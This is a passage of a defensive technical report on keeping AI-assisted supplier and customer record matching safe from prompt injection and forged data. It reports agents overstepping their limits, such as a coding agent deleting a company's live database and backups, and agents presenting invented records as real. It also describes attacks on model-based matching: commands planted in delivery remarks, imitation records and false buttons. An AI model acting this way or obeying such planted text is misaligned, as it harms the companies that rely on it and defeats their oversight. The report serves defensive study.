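Leaving a field out of the prompt keeps it out of the provider's storage, the logs, the test sets and any model trained on them. The refund note barely helps identify Keller, so the manufacturer loses almost nothing by leaving it out. Removing the agent account's access to the note as well would prevent anyone who stole the account's token from using it to read the note.

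Withholding identifiers to protect privacy is riskier, because a model that can't see identity numbers might merge two people who share a name, like the two men on Pakistan's list, and one could then see the other's data. The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a purpose, but it does not forbid using an identifier that is needed for matching.

Providers also offer shorter retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company won't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. The stated exception is for images that may show child sexual abuse. Customers need OpenAI's approval, and the documentation excludes some services, including batches, uploaded files, test sets, hosted indexes and fine-tuning. A company with a zero-retention agreement could still leave Keller's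 record on OpenAI's servers for years in a forgotten test set.

Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days under a policy in force since June 9, 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It does so because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Employees cannot read the data by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

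The policy applies to most customers that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as an affected model but gives eligible customers a temporary exemption. Anthropic plans to replace the exemption with a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Customers can also keep zero retention by using Anthropic's other models, which may be good enough to compare two addresses.

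Deleting data quickly limits how much a thief can find on a given day. It would have done little to protect Cloudflare's support cases, which the company needed to keep, and a provider's deletion schedule doesn't affect the manufacturer's own logs.

### Matching without readable identifiers

Masking replaces an identifier with a placeholder before the prompt leaves the company. If the software replaces Keller's name with "Person A" and Kellner's with "Person B", the provider doesn't learn either name. But masking also hides from the model that the names differ by only one letter, which is the reason for comparing the records. Giving identical names the same placeholder preserves only exact matches.

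The software could compare the names before masking them and send the model only the results, such as "surnames similar, same building, date of birth missing". This hides the identifiers but loses much of the advantage of using a model. A model may recognise two spellings of the same Arabic name, whereas software that compares letters finds only a partial match.

The sanctions tests give a rough idea of how much masking could reduce matching accuracy. Huyut's fuzzy search missed many respelled names, and Allen and Hatfield's models raised far fewer false alarms than fuzzy matching did. Both tests used readable names, so neither measures the effect of masking directly. But a system that sends a model only the results of fuzzy comparison could lose much of that improvement.

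Privacy-preserving record linkage is an older approach that compares encoded identifiers without a language model. A common version splits each surname into pairs of neighbouring letters. A hash function, which uses a secret key to turn each pair into seemingly random numbers, then selects several positions in a long row of zeros, and the software changes those positions to ones. It compares two rows using the Dice coefficient

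D = 2c / (a + b)

where a and b are the numbers of ones in the two rows and c is the number of positions where both have a one. "Keller" has five letter pairs and "Kellner" has six, of which they share four (ke, el, ll and er). Applied to the pairs themselves, the formula gives 8/11, or about 0.73, and the encoded rows give a similar figure. Encoding the whole surname at once would make the two look unrelated.

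Comparing encoded identifiers can work about as well as comparing readable text. In 2014, Randall and colleagues tested this on more than 26 million Australian hospital admission records and found no difference in linkage quality between it and the usual statistical method using unencrypted identifiers. Both methods compare spellings, so the result does not show that encoding can perform as well as a language model on transliterated names.

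Encoded records can still reveal names because the same surname always produces the same row. Someone with a large encoded file can guess that the most frequent row stands for the most common surname. Anyone who has the key can encode a list of names and look for each one in the file. The company must therefore keep the key away from whoever stores the encoded records. It must also still treat the records as personal data, because it can link them back to customers.

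The manufacturer already holds both records in readable form, so encoding is most useful to it when a partner or outside service has to compare its customers with another company's. A language model cannot do anything useful with the encoded rows. The manufacturer can still reduce what it sends to a model by using ordinary rules on its own computers to decide the clear pairs and sending only the doubtful ones, with names readable and notes removed.

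### Hosting the model in-house

A company that runs the model on its own machines can process the names without sending them to a provider. This keeps them out of the provider's 30-day logs and beyond the reach of any court order addressed to the provider. The names can still leak from the company's own logs, test sets and index, and from any fine-tuned model.

Hosting the model also doesn't fix wrong merges or accounts with too many rights. The company may have to use a weaker model, since the strongest ones are available only through their developers and a few cloud services, and a weaker model could make more wrong merges. Hosting the model would not have prevented the Klue and Drift thefts either, because the thieves used valid tokens to take the data from customer databases. If the manufacturer hosts its own model but leaves an old tool connected to its customer database, a thief can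 still take Keller's record through that tool.

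## Input isolation: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The manufacturer cannot control what Tarnbeck types into the portal, but it can control where the text goes next. Input isolation measures keep untrusted text from influencing decisions it should not. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle behind most of them: once an agent has read untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. The system should stay safe even if the text deceives the model.

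The simplest way to isolate untrusted text is to leave the field that contains it out of the prompt. When a model has to read the text, the methods range from marking where the text begins and ends, which the model can ignore, to rules enforced by ordinary software.

### Leaving fields out and restricting the rest

If the software leaves the delivery remarks out of the matching prompt, neither a planted command nor an imitation record in that field can affect the match. Ordinary code can still copy the remarks to the golden record, so the warehouse loses no information. No other method gives stronger protection for that field and that decision. But other models may read the copied remarks, so the company has to decide separately for each prompt which fields to include.

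Some fields are still useful in a form that leaves the supplier little room to insert instructions. The software can reduce the tax number to its digits and reject anything else. The model doesn't need either bank account number, because ordinary code can compare the two and put only "accounts differ" in the prompt.

The legal name is harder to restrict, since firms choose their own names. The software can limit its length, change "Limited" to "Ltd" and remove characters such as braces and quotation marks, which help an attacker imitate a record. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for a coding agent that needs outside documentation. A separate model converts the documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The agent sees only this list, so a planted command could reach it only by surviving the conversion.

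Removing punctuation can make models less accurate. When Choi and colleagues stripped quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields in JSON data, the success rate of forgeries fell from 31–43% to at most 3%. However, the models' accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 81–85% to 68–72%, because the fields held web addresses and file paths that the models needed. Supplier names contain fewer such characters, so removing them would probably reduce accuracy less.

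These restrictions don't make a value true. The account ending in 9026 has the right number of digits, whoever owns it.

### Marking text as data

Spotlighting puts special marks around outside text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against planted commands that posed as important messages. The share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal fell only from 42.2% to 32.1%. Repeating the user's request after the outside text worked better, lowering the share to 21.8%. Today's models ignore far more planted commands even without marks, but a supplier who knows or guesses the marks can still imitate the closing one.

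A random mark is harder to imitate. Choi and colleagues added six random characters to the end of every field name and told the model to trust only fields with the right ending. In the Tarnbeck prompt, "origin" might become "origin_f7x9k2" for one comparison and get a different ending for the next. A thief who writes a fake origin label in the delivery remarks cannot know the ending in advance.

This reduced successful forgeries in JSON data to 3% or less on all six models. The rate stayed at or below 3% even when the researchers gave the attacker the correct characters, but in web pages a correct guess restored most of the attack's success. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed for four models and fell by five to seven percentage points for the two Claude models. OpenAI's Atlas browser already numbers the buttons on a page randomly, and a false "Read More" button that worked on three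 other browser agents failed against it.

Random endings protect individual fields better than they protect lists. In a larger test, the attacks that still worked added a forged item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a list it had to total. The agent counted the item even though its fields had the wrong endings. A model choosing from ten candidate records for Tarnbeck might therefore also consider a forged eleventh record that someone wrote into the delivery remarks.

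### Filters that block or clean

A filter examines outside text before the main model reads it. The simplest kind blocks everything it flags as suspicious, which can prevent an agent from doing most of its work. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) reports a test of a blocking detector placed in front of GPT-4o in the simulated workplaces of the AgentDojo benchmark. No attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 69% to 7%. A matching system could send blocked records to a data steward instead of stopping, but with a detector like this one, stewards would again have to read most of the queue.

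Cleaning filters remove only the offending words. Wang and colleagues built DataFilter, a small language model that takes the user's request and the outside text and returns the text without planted commands. They trained it on about 19,000 ordinary examples and on copies with a command from another example inserted. It handles JSON one field at a time, so the cleaned record stays valid. On GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of commands posing as important messages from 42.2% to 0.2%, and the agent's usefulness fell by about 1% across several benchmarks.

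CommandSans classifies each token by whether it is part of an instruction to an AI system, then deletes those that are. Das and colleagues chose a kind of model that cannot follow instructions, so that an attacker could not give the filter orders. The better of their two versions cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 34.7% to 3.5% without reducing the number of tasks completed.

Some instructions in master data are meant for people, such as "Use gate 3, ring ahead" for a delivery driver. CommandSans is designed to leave these alone, because its training examples marked only instructions meant for an AI. DataFilter is prompted to remove imperative sentences that don't serve the user's task, so it could delete the gate number when the task is matching suppliers. The deletion does no harm if the filtered text goes only into the prompt. But storing the filtered text may lose real delivery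 instructions, while storing the original leaves any planted command in the golden record, so every model that later reads the record needs its own filter.

Neither filter was tested on suppliers' records. The gains from CommandSans were smaller on tables, which its training data did not closely resemble. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the most sophisticated attacks may get past DataFilter, as they get past other defences. Attackers can adapt to a filter once they can test against it.

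Both filters also look for commands, and forged data contain none. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely used input filter, flagged 326 of the 935 planted commands that Choi and colleagues tried, but none of their 108 forgeries. Choi and colleagues suggest also training filters on forged records, which might help them detect imitation punctuation. No filter of this kind could recognise a false account number, because nothing in its wording is suspicious.

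### One pair per call

If a model receives only one pair of records per call, and an agent starts each pair with an empty history, a command in Tarnbeck's remarks can't carry over into a decision about an unrelated paint supplier. However, the company gives up the savings from batching.

A company that wants to keep batching could try to detect attacked batches. Yue and Yao trained a small classifier on the numbers that a model computes internally while it reads a batch, and it recognised attacked batches with about 95% accuracy. Commercial providers do not normally give access to these numbers.

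Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the separated design "map-reduce", after a method for splitting up large computations. In their example, an agent finds this month's invoices among many files. A separate, isolated model call reads each file and answers only yes or no, and the system then collects the files marked yes. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be wrongly marked as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the system treats any other file.

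Matching fits this pattern less neatly because each call needs two records, so text from the portal can affect what happens to the purchasing record next to it. The manufacturer could separate them further by borrowing the paper's design for screening job applications, in which one call per CV extracts a fixed set of facts, such as years of experience. Separate calls would reduce the portal record and the purchasing record to a normalised name, country and line of business, and ordinary code would compare the results. The portal text would then never share a prompt with purchasing's data, so it could not imitate a purchasing record beside the real one. The drawback is that no call would contain both names, and the model recognises two spellings of one foreign name by seeing them together.

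### A quarantined model and a separate planner

A quarantined model is a model call that may read untrusted text but has no tools and returns only restricted output. In 2023, Willison proposed pairing it with a privileged model. The privileged model takes the steward's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never reads the records. When a step requires reading a record, it hands that step to the quarantined model.

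The planner still needs to get the result without reading text that an attacker may have written. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) allows only certain types of data to pass back to the privileged model, including a choice from a fixed list but not free text. For the Tarnbeck pair, the list could be "match", "no match" and "unsure". Information may flow freely in the other direction, which doesn't expose the planner to injected commands but can leak secrets. If the planner includes the contract price in its request, the quarantined model could encode it in its answers, although each answer can carry very little information when there are only three options.

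Another option is to put the result in a variable that the planner can use but not read. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, takes this approach. Its planner turns the user's request into a program before any outside text arrives. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the quarantined model where the program says to. A plan for the manufacturer's match queue might look like this:

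```
for each pair (a, b) in the match queue:
    answer = quarantined_model("Same firm?", a.name, b.name)
    if answer is "match":
        draft_merge(a, b, keep the purchasing bank account)
    else:
        leave the pair for a steward
```

Suppose Tarnbeck's name field contains a command to export the supplier list. The quarantined model may follow the command, but it has no export tool, and the interpreter runs only the steps in the program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked definitions and proofs to show that when the plan is fixed and the quarantined model has no tools, an injection cannot add an action. It can affect the outcome only through the values that the plan computes with.

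Those values can still do harm. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has a quarantined model write a reply to an e-mail using the user's private notes. A planted command makes the model quote the notes in the reply, and the plan then sends the reply as intended. A matching system has the same weakness if the quarantined model is allowed to read the contract price and write a free-text comment that the supplier can see. The fixed answers in the program above avoid this problem but give the steward no explanation.

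A forged record can also cause the quarantined model to return a wrong answer in the right format. In the program above, the worst result would be merging two different firms and keeping purchasing's bank account. If the plan instead used the model to choose which account to keep, the model could choose 9026.

### Code that processes records no model reads

A model can write a program to process records without reading any of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that answers questions from a database this way. The model writes the query and the code that analyses the results, and ordinary software runs both. No model reads the results, so text planted in the database cannot influence one. A malicious user request could still make the model write harmful code, so they recommend running the code in a sandbox with only the connections it needs.

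The manufacturer could have a model write a program for the normalising step from the column names and a description of the rules. The program would strip spaces from tax numbers, change "Limited" to "Ltd" and flag pairs of records with identical tax numbers. If suppliers planted commands in their records, the program would treat them as text. The column names are safe if the manufacturer's administrators wrote them, but an agent that maps the columns of a new supplier's file reads headings that the supplier chose, which could contain commands.

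A model that never sees the data also cannot adapt its program to it. If some tax numbers begin with a country code, an ordinary agent will adjust its program when it sees one, but an isolated model may write a program that mishandles thousands of rows. Developers can reduce this problem by testing the program on invented rows and having an employee examine the failures. But code cannot replace judgement for the doubtful pairs in the match queue.

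### Rules on where a value may go

Data-flow tracking labels each value with its origin and enforces rules on where it may go. One rule for the manufacturer could be: a value from a supplier form may not reach the bank-account field. To enforce it, the software records a set O(v) of all the sources that contributed to a value v. When a program or model computes a new value from several others, the new value receives all their sources:

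O(f(v₁, …, vₙ)) = O(v₁) ∪ … ∪ O(vₙ)

The software then allows v into the bank-account field only if "portal" is not in O(v). The account ending in 9026 has the set {portal}, so the software refuses it. The account ending in 4471 has the set {purchasing}, so it may stay. A fake origin label in the delivery remarks has no effect, because the software attached the real label to the whole field before any model read it.

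The rule also applies to a model's answers. Suppose a model reads both records and returns one account as correct. Its answer has the set {purchasing, portal}, so the software rejects it, even if the answer is 4471. The software can't detect whether the portal text affected the answer.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, use a more general rule with two labels for each value. Confidentiality, C, records how secret a value is, and integrity, I, how far the company can trust it. A value s may flow to a destination d only if

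C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(s) ≥ I(d)

A value may go to a destination only if the destination is approved for information at least as secret as the value (the confidentiality condition) and the value is at least as trustworthy as the destination requires (the integrity condition). The integrity condition keeps 9026 out of the bank-account field. The confidentiality condition keeps the €41.20 price out of the delivery remarks, which Tarnbeck can read. It also blocks "ref. 4120" if the model that wrote it had read the price. A value computed from several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. A summary of an untrusted e-mail is therefore untrusted, and passing a value through a quarantined model does not make it trustworthy.

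Labels must also be stored with the data they describe. In SPA's main example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's payment account, then on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. SPA stores the account with its label and shows the planner only a description of what is stored. The account number is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday, so the payment tool can reject it. A master data system needs to keep labels in the same way for values that a model uses months after they are stored.

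Decisions can carry information, just as values can. In the program for the match queue, the bank account comes from purchasing, but whether the merge happens depends on an answer influenced by portal text. Strict tracking applies that answer's label to every step inside the condition. Systems that track only copied values would allow the merge. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that such systems give a weaker guarantee, because an attacker can leak data efficiently through decisions alone.

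The rules can also be enforced in the database, where they apply to every agent that connects to it. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes a prototype called FlowGuard, which rewrites each query so that it also checks the rules. One rule requires data to be marked "sanitized", and the mark is false by default for anything that users or agents write. FlowGuard drops from the answer any row to which unsanitised data contributed. Other rules govern updates. For example, a user's status can change to "verified" only from "created". The manufacturer could use a similar rule to refuse a new bank account unless finance has marked it as confirmed.

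In early tests with one simple rule, FlowGuard added almost no time to most standard database queries. But it checks queries one at a time, so it can miss untrusted text that reaches a prompt through a series of queries that each obey the rules. Extending the checks to other software is even harder because each system records how data moves in its own way.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that when software refuses a forbidden write, an attacker who can see the contents of the refused request may still learn the secret that the refusal was meant to protect. Showing only which tool the software refused is harmless. A portal should therefore not tell Tarnbeck that it has rejected the remark "ref. 4120".

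### Making the rules less strict

Labels on whole records are easy to manage but block too much. If the entire portal record counts as untrusted, a correction to a street address needs the same approval as a new bank account. Labels on single fields are more precise, but a model reads all the fields as one stream of tokens and may combine them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies choosing what to label separately as an open difficulty. Practical options include following existing boundaries between messages or boundaries specific to the type of data. Master data systems have an advantage over e-mail assistants because many already store the origin of each record and specify who may write each field.

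Some agents need more freedom than a quarantined model has. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets an agent keep its tools but lowers the agent's integrity label once it reads untrusted data from outside. An agent could then open Tarnbeck's website and keep searching, but the software would refuse any later attempt to write to the golden record.

A company can also raise a value's label, though Girrens and Wang suggest allowing this only for a specific purpose and after an explicit check. A steward who calls Tarnbeck and confirms the new account number could mark it as fit for the bank-account field, while the rest of the portal record stays untrusted. Digital signatures might justify looser rules for some sources. An extract signed by an official company register shows who issued it, whereas a portal entry shows only which login someone used.

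All these rules depend on people writing them correctly. If an administrator mistakenly labels the portal as trusted, the software will enforce that label.

### The defences compared

Choi and colleagues tested several of these methods on their GPT-5.2 agent, using the same 108 data injections that had misled it about half the time without any added defence.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
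|---|---|---|
| No added defence | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | Looks for planted commands | 50.0% |
| Review by another model | Compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Fixed plan | Chooses the actions before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field-name suffixes | Makes trusted fields hard to imitate | 28.7% |
| Quarantined model without tracking | Separates reading from planning | 25.0% |
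| Quarantined model with ordinary tracking | Adds labels and rules for values | 23.1% |
| Policy sandbox | Restricts actions and the values they may use | 22.2% |
| Quarantined model with strict tracking | Also tracks values that affect decisions | 0% |

Results with the input filter and with no added defence differed by only one attack out of 108, so the filter had no measurable effect. Planted commands succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against any of the defences, so a company that tested only commands could buy any of them and wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

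The other model, which reviewed the agent's actions, allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and sent 14 to a person, giving the right reason for only one of the 14. The agent was still doing what the user had asked, but with forged data, so its actions looked reasonable. A fixed plan had the same limitation, because the attacks left the plan intact and changed the values it used.

All three versions of the quarantined model come from CaMeL. Ordinary tracking probably works better than its result suggests, because the researchers found a bug that removed the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. They reported it to CaMeL's makers, and a corrected version might do much better. Strict tracking stopped all the forgeries in this test, but the test doesn't show whether a company needs strict tracking to stop most forgeries.

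When there were no attacks, strict tracking cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 86.5% with no added defence to 36.5%. Random suffixes reduced it only to 83.3%, and the policy sandbox to 81.4%. For a company that can't redesign its matching software, random suffixes may be the best first step, because they require only a change to how the software writes the prompt.

Girrens and Wang found a similar drop in completed tasks with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. With SPA's fixed plan but no flow rules, the agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks, and four of 949 attacks (0.4%) succeeded. With the rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of the tasks. The software rejected about half of the plans, usually because they passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input. The rules stopped few additional attacks relative to the number of tasks lost, but this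 benchmark tests them only weakly. They are meant for attacker-chosen values, such as the account on the invoice, while most of the benchmark's attacks were planted commands, which the fixed plan already handled.

Strict tracking could interfere with master data work more or less than it does with office assistants. Office assistants do many different jobs, and nobody can write precise rules for all of them. A matching agent does one job on known fields, so the manufacturer can protect the bank account strictly and leave the delivery remarks alone. But almost every useful match depends on something a supplier wrote. If the manufacturer required trusted input for all merges, strict tracking would send nearly every one to a steward.

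Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining methods, and the ones that suit Tarnbeck cost little. The software would leave out the remarks and the price, send each pair to a quarantined model with an empty history, and accept only three possible answers. A fixed program would draft the merge, and a rule would protect the bank account. A wrong answer could still produce a wrong merge, but it could not change where the manufacturer sends Tarnbeck's money.

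### Why isolation cannot guarantee a correct match

The remaining risk follows from an argument with three premises:

1. Matching requires reading names and descriptions that outsiders wrote.
2. Any text that a matching system reads can influence its answer.
3. Isolation limits what an answer can affect, but does not compare it with the facts.

If all three are true, isolation can confine an attack to a wrong value but cannot guarantee a right one.

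If every supplier had a correct tax number, one line of code could match most records without a model reading names such as "Tarnbeck". Companies should use exact identifiers where they have them, which would keep planted text from affecting many records. This would help least with the pairs that now go to models, because those often have a missing or conflicting number. Private customers such as Ines Keller may have no common identifier. Suppliers can also enter the tax number themselves in the portal, so someone who registers with Tarnbeck's number gets an exact match without having to trick a model. An identifier reduces this risk only if someone has verified that it belongs to the firm using it.

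Fixed-format answers are a weaker defense because they restrict only the model's output. A model that returns only "match", "no match" or "unsure" still has to read the untrusted names. The format does limit how much an attacker can achieve with each answer. Three options carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, which is far too little to contain an export command or a bank account number, but a false "match" can still merge two different firms.

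Any text that a matching system reads can influence its answer, even if the text contains no command. The system has to respond to names to match records, so a firm that registers as "Tarnbeck Fasteners Holdings" influences the answer through the same words that an honest firm uses to identify itself. GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2% of the planted commands in AgentDojo, and models may become so good at ignoring commands that this route hardly matters, but names would still influence the answer.

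In the job application example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a malicious CV can still raise its own rating, but so could a particularly good-looking one. If isolation leaves an attacker able only to lie about their own record, the company faces the same kind of fraud it faced before it used models. That would be a large improvement over an agent that can leak prices or alter other suppliers' records. The tests didn't quite show this, because forged data still deceived the quarantined model in a quarter of the attacks, and many of those forgeries would not have fooled a clerk who could see where one field ended and the next began.

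The remaining premise is hardest to accept for strict tracking, which guarantees only where a value came from but seems to guarantee something about the value itself. If the rule keeps 9026 out of the bank-account field, the golden record keeps 4471, which protects the manufacturer from a thief. But if Tarnbeck really has changed banks, the rule has preserved a wrong value and the next payment goes to a closed account. A clerk can also mistype a number in the purchasing system, and the software will accept it because of its label.

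Comparing independent sources would do more. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention combining results by a method that tolerates tampering with individual inputs. For a supplier, this could be a majority vote among several registers, which one forged record could not win. The sources must be independent, so two systems that both copied the account from the portal count as one. To find out which account is right, someone has to ask Tarnbeck through a channel that the portal's user does not control.

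## Checks between a proposal and the write

An attack that gets past input isolation produces a bad proposal, but the golden record stays correct until that proposal is written. The manufacturer therefore has one more chance to keep the account ending in 9026 out of the record. Ordinary code can run some checks and a data steward can do others, although experiments suggest that people approve many harmful requests when an agent asks them to.

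### A fixed form for proposals

Software can check an agent's proposed change if it is submitted as a form with separate entries for the record identifier, the field, the old value, the new value and the evidence. It cannot reliably check a sentence such as "merge these two and use the newer bank details", because it first has to work out which records and details the agent means. The table shows an example form for a change to Tarnbeck's bank account.

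| Part | Entry for Tarnbeck | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | Supplier 1184 | Code, from the pair it sent to the model |
| Field | Bank account | The model, from a fixed list |
| Old value | Ends in 4471 | Code, from the golden record |
| New value | Ends in 9026 | Code, from the source field that the model selected |
| Evidence | Portal record, bank account field | The model selects the field; code adds its origin and date |

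As far as possible, the model chooses which source record a value comes from, and code copies the value. A model that typed the account number itself could get a digit wrong or take the number from an imitation record in the delivery remarks. If the model can only select fields from the two source records, it can't use the imitation record, which doesn't exist in the database. It also can't bring the paint company into the merge by naming supplier 2210, because code fills in the record identifier.

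Some proposed values, such as a country that the model infers from an address, aren't in any source. The model has to supply these values, but the form can restrict the country to a list of country codes. Code should label the origin of such a value as "model", so that nobody later mistakes it for a clerk's entry. The form can also have space for the model's reasons, as long as no automatic check relies on them.

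A merge can change many fields at once. Code can calculate the result in advance and list every field that would change, in the same format. For Tarnbeck, the list would include the bank account even if a planted command had made the model omit it from its comment.

Just before the write, the software should compare the proposal's old value with the current value in the database. If they differ, someone has changed the record since the model read it, and the software should discard the proposal. If they match, the software should write exactly what is on the stored form. If it asked the model to produce the change again, the result could differ from what the steward approved.

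### Automatic checks

The agent's database account should allow only the operations its job requires. To match suppliers, the agent needs to read a few fields and draft merges, but not delete records or publish drafts. Reltio separates read-only agents from those that can merge records or reject matches, and it limits each action to what the person using the agent may do. But stewards usually have broad rights, and an agent working for a steward will have them too unless the company gives it fewer.

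*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking each action first against deny rules, which nothing overrides, and then against allow rules, which let low-risk actions through. A person decides about everything else. The manufacturer could deny deletions, allow the removal of spaces from tax numbers and send merges to a steward. An operation that nobody anticipated when writing the rules would also go to a person instead of straight to the database.

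Deny rules should also cover the fields a model may never change. For the manufacturer, these include the bank account, the origin label, the flag that blocks a supplier for fraud, and the phone number staff use to confirm changes. Data-flow rules can make exceptions for values from trusted sources, but a plain ban is easier to get right. The software must apply the ban to the results of merges as well as direct edits.

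Format checks catch typing errors. An international bank account number contains two check digits that code can calculate from the rest, so most mistyped numbers fail the check. The thief's number passes because it belongs to a real account. In a registry check, code sends Tarnbeck's tax number to an official register and compares the registered name and address with the supplier record. This can expose an invented firm, but not someone who signs up using Tarnbeck's own details. Company registers also generally don't list bank accounts.

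Code should check the registry without a model, because a coded lookup returns a few fixed fields from one known source. Reltio's *Prompt samples for Resolver* offers web research for verifying addresses. This research may find facts that no register contains, but the supplier could have written the pages.

A cap on the number of changes limits the damage when many are wrong at once. Microsoft uses one in Entra Connect Sync, which copies user accounts from a company's own directory to Microsoft's cloud. By default, if an export would delete more than 500 objects, the software stops before deleting any of them and e-mails an administrator. Even renaming one unit in the directory can cause mass deletions, because it can take everyone in the unit out of the synchronisation, and the software would then delete their cloud accounts. Microsoft advises administrators who often need more deletions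 to raise the limit instead of turning it off.

The manufacturer could cap merges per run in the same way, slightly above the number a normal run produces. It should also set a daily limit, because an agent could otherwise stay under the cap in each of a hundred runs. No useful cap would stop the thief at Tarnbeck, who needs only one change.

### Undoing a merge

A system can undo a merge only if it has kept the original records. Reltio stores each merge in a merge tree and lists the contributing records in the surviving one. An optional feature tests merged records again when a source value changes and separates them if they no longer match. By default, Reltio exempts merges that a steward made by hand or that a program made through its merge interface. An agent's merges are probably exempt. If so, correcting the false data in the portal would not separate Tarnbeck from the paint company,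 and someone would have to notice the mistake and undo the merge.

Reversing a merge may not reach every copy. Reltio doesn't pass an unmerge on to Salesforce, so the records there stay merged, although changes to single values do get through. Under the rules for unmerging people's names in Workday's *Reference*, updates made to the surviving record since the merge stay in place, and staff must cancel some changes before they can unmerge the records. If a supplier system treated bank accounts this way, an account that a thief added after a wrong merge would remain on the surviving record after the unmerge.

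Some products cannot undo a merge. Oracle's *Traditional method for resolving duplicates* describes an irreversible merge and says that many customers hesitate to use it for that reason. The alternative is to link the two records, which marks them as duplicates but leaves both intact. Linking suits doubtful pairs even in systems with reversible merges, because the payment system can keep using the old record until a person has confirmed the match.

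A company that finds a planted sentence also has to know which merges to reverse. CluedIn's *How Does Agentic MDM Automate Data Operations?* recommends logging the records an agent inspected, its suggestion, its evidence, the approver and the outcome. The manufacturer can search such a log for every proposal the model made after reading Tarnbeck's remarks. A log of only completed merges would omit cases where the sentence made the model reject a correct match.

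### Calling the supplier about bank details

No automatic check can establish who owns the account ending in 9026. A wrong account can lead to supplier fraud, and a bank may be unable to recover the payment, so the manufacturer should require two employees to confirm each change. One calls Tarnbeck on a number that was on file before the request and asks for the new account number. The other compares Tarnbeck's answer with the form and releases the change if they match.

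The call works because it uses a channel that the thief probably doesn't control. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an agent's action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't also produce the approval. The same reasoning applies to a stolen portal account. A thief logged in as Tarnbeck can answer a confirmation message in the portal, and can also answer a call to any new telephone number they supplied.

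The telephone number therefore has to come from a source the thief could not have changed. Someone with a stolen password could change Tarnbeck's telephone number in January and its bank account in March, when the thief's number would already be "on file". The Baltimore fraud also began with a fake contact form. The manufacturer can use the number in the signed contract, or keep old numbers with their dates and confirm a new one by calling the previous one. An agent that updates contact details from the web could also defeat the check without changing the bank account, so the telephone number belongs on the list of fields that models may never change.

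The caller should ask Tarnbeck to state the account number instead of reading it out for confirmation, because a busy bookkeeper may say yes without comparing every digit. The second employee protects the company if the first one skips the call, misunderstands the answer or is involved in the fraud. But the second employee has to see a record of the call, since approving the change only because a colleague already has adds almost no protection. Even a careful call fails if the thief works in Tarnbeck's accounts department and answers the telephone.

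### Ordinary errors by agents

Permissions, caps and reversals are also useful when nobody is attacking. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) of the data security company Cyera counted 188 incidents in which AI systems harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. In one case, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was working on a task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy. In another, a data enrichment program got stuck in a loop and made 2.3 million calls to an outside service in a weekend.

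An account without the right to delete would have stopped the PocketOS agent, and a cap would have stopped the loop. Halamish and Tokarev also found 23 cases of silent damage, such as invented records that an agent presented as real. Format checks would miss many of these, because an invented address can be correctly formatted. A proposal form with a required source field would catch an invented value that isn't in any source.

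The count of 188 is less reliable than these examples. The researchers collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussions. They cleaned and sorted the reports with a series of Claude Opus 4.7 prompts, then reviewed the results by hand and arrived at 344 verified cases. They don't report how often the reviewers overruled the model. They describe the 188 once as cases of direct harm without an attacker and once as cases that involved companies' live systems. Their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344.

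Three supposedly separate incidents, including the enrichment loop, each ended in a bill of $47,000, so they may be versions of the same story. Other cases are GitHub complaints from individual users, which may be accurate but are hard to verify. Most of the destructive cases involved coding agents, not master data. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, but they have no figure for how many agents were in use, so the rise doesn't show that agents became more dangerous. Cyera also sells protection against such incidents. The collection is good evidence that agents can cause serious damage without an attacker, but it can't show how often this happens.

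### How well people review an agent's requests

A steward who sees only the model's account of a proposal has little basis for rejecting it. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the coding agents asked the user before running a command or accepting a change, but their messages repeated the model's mistaken account. The on-screen reasoning described a forged comment as the maintainer's fix. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click an element on the page without specifying which one. A developer could have discovered the attack by checking the original code, but would have had to repeat the work they had given to the agent.

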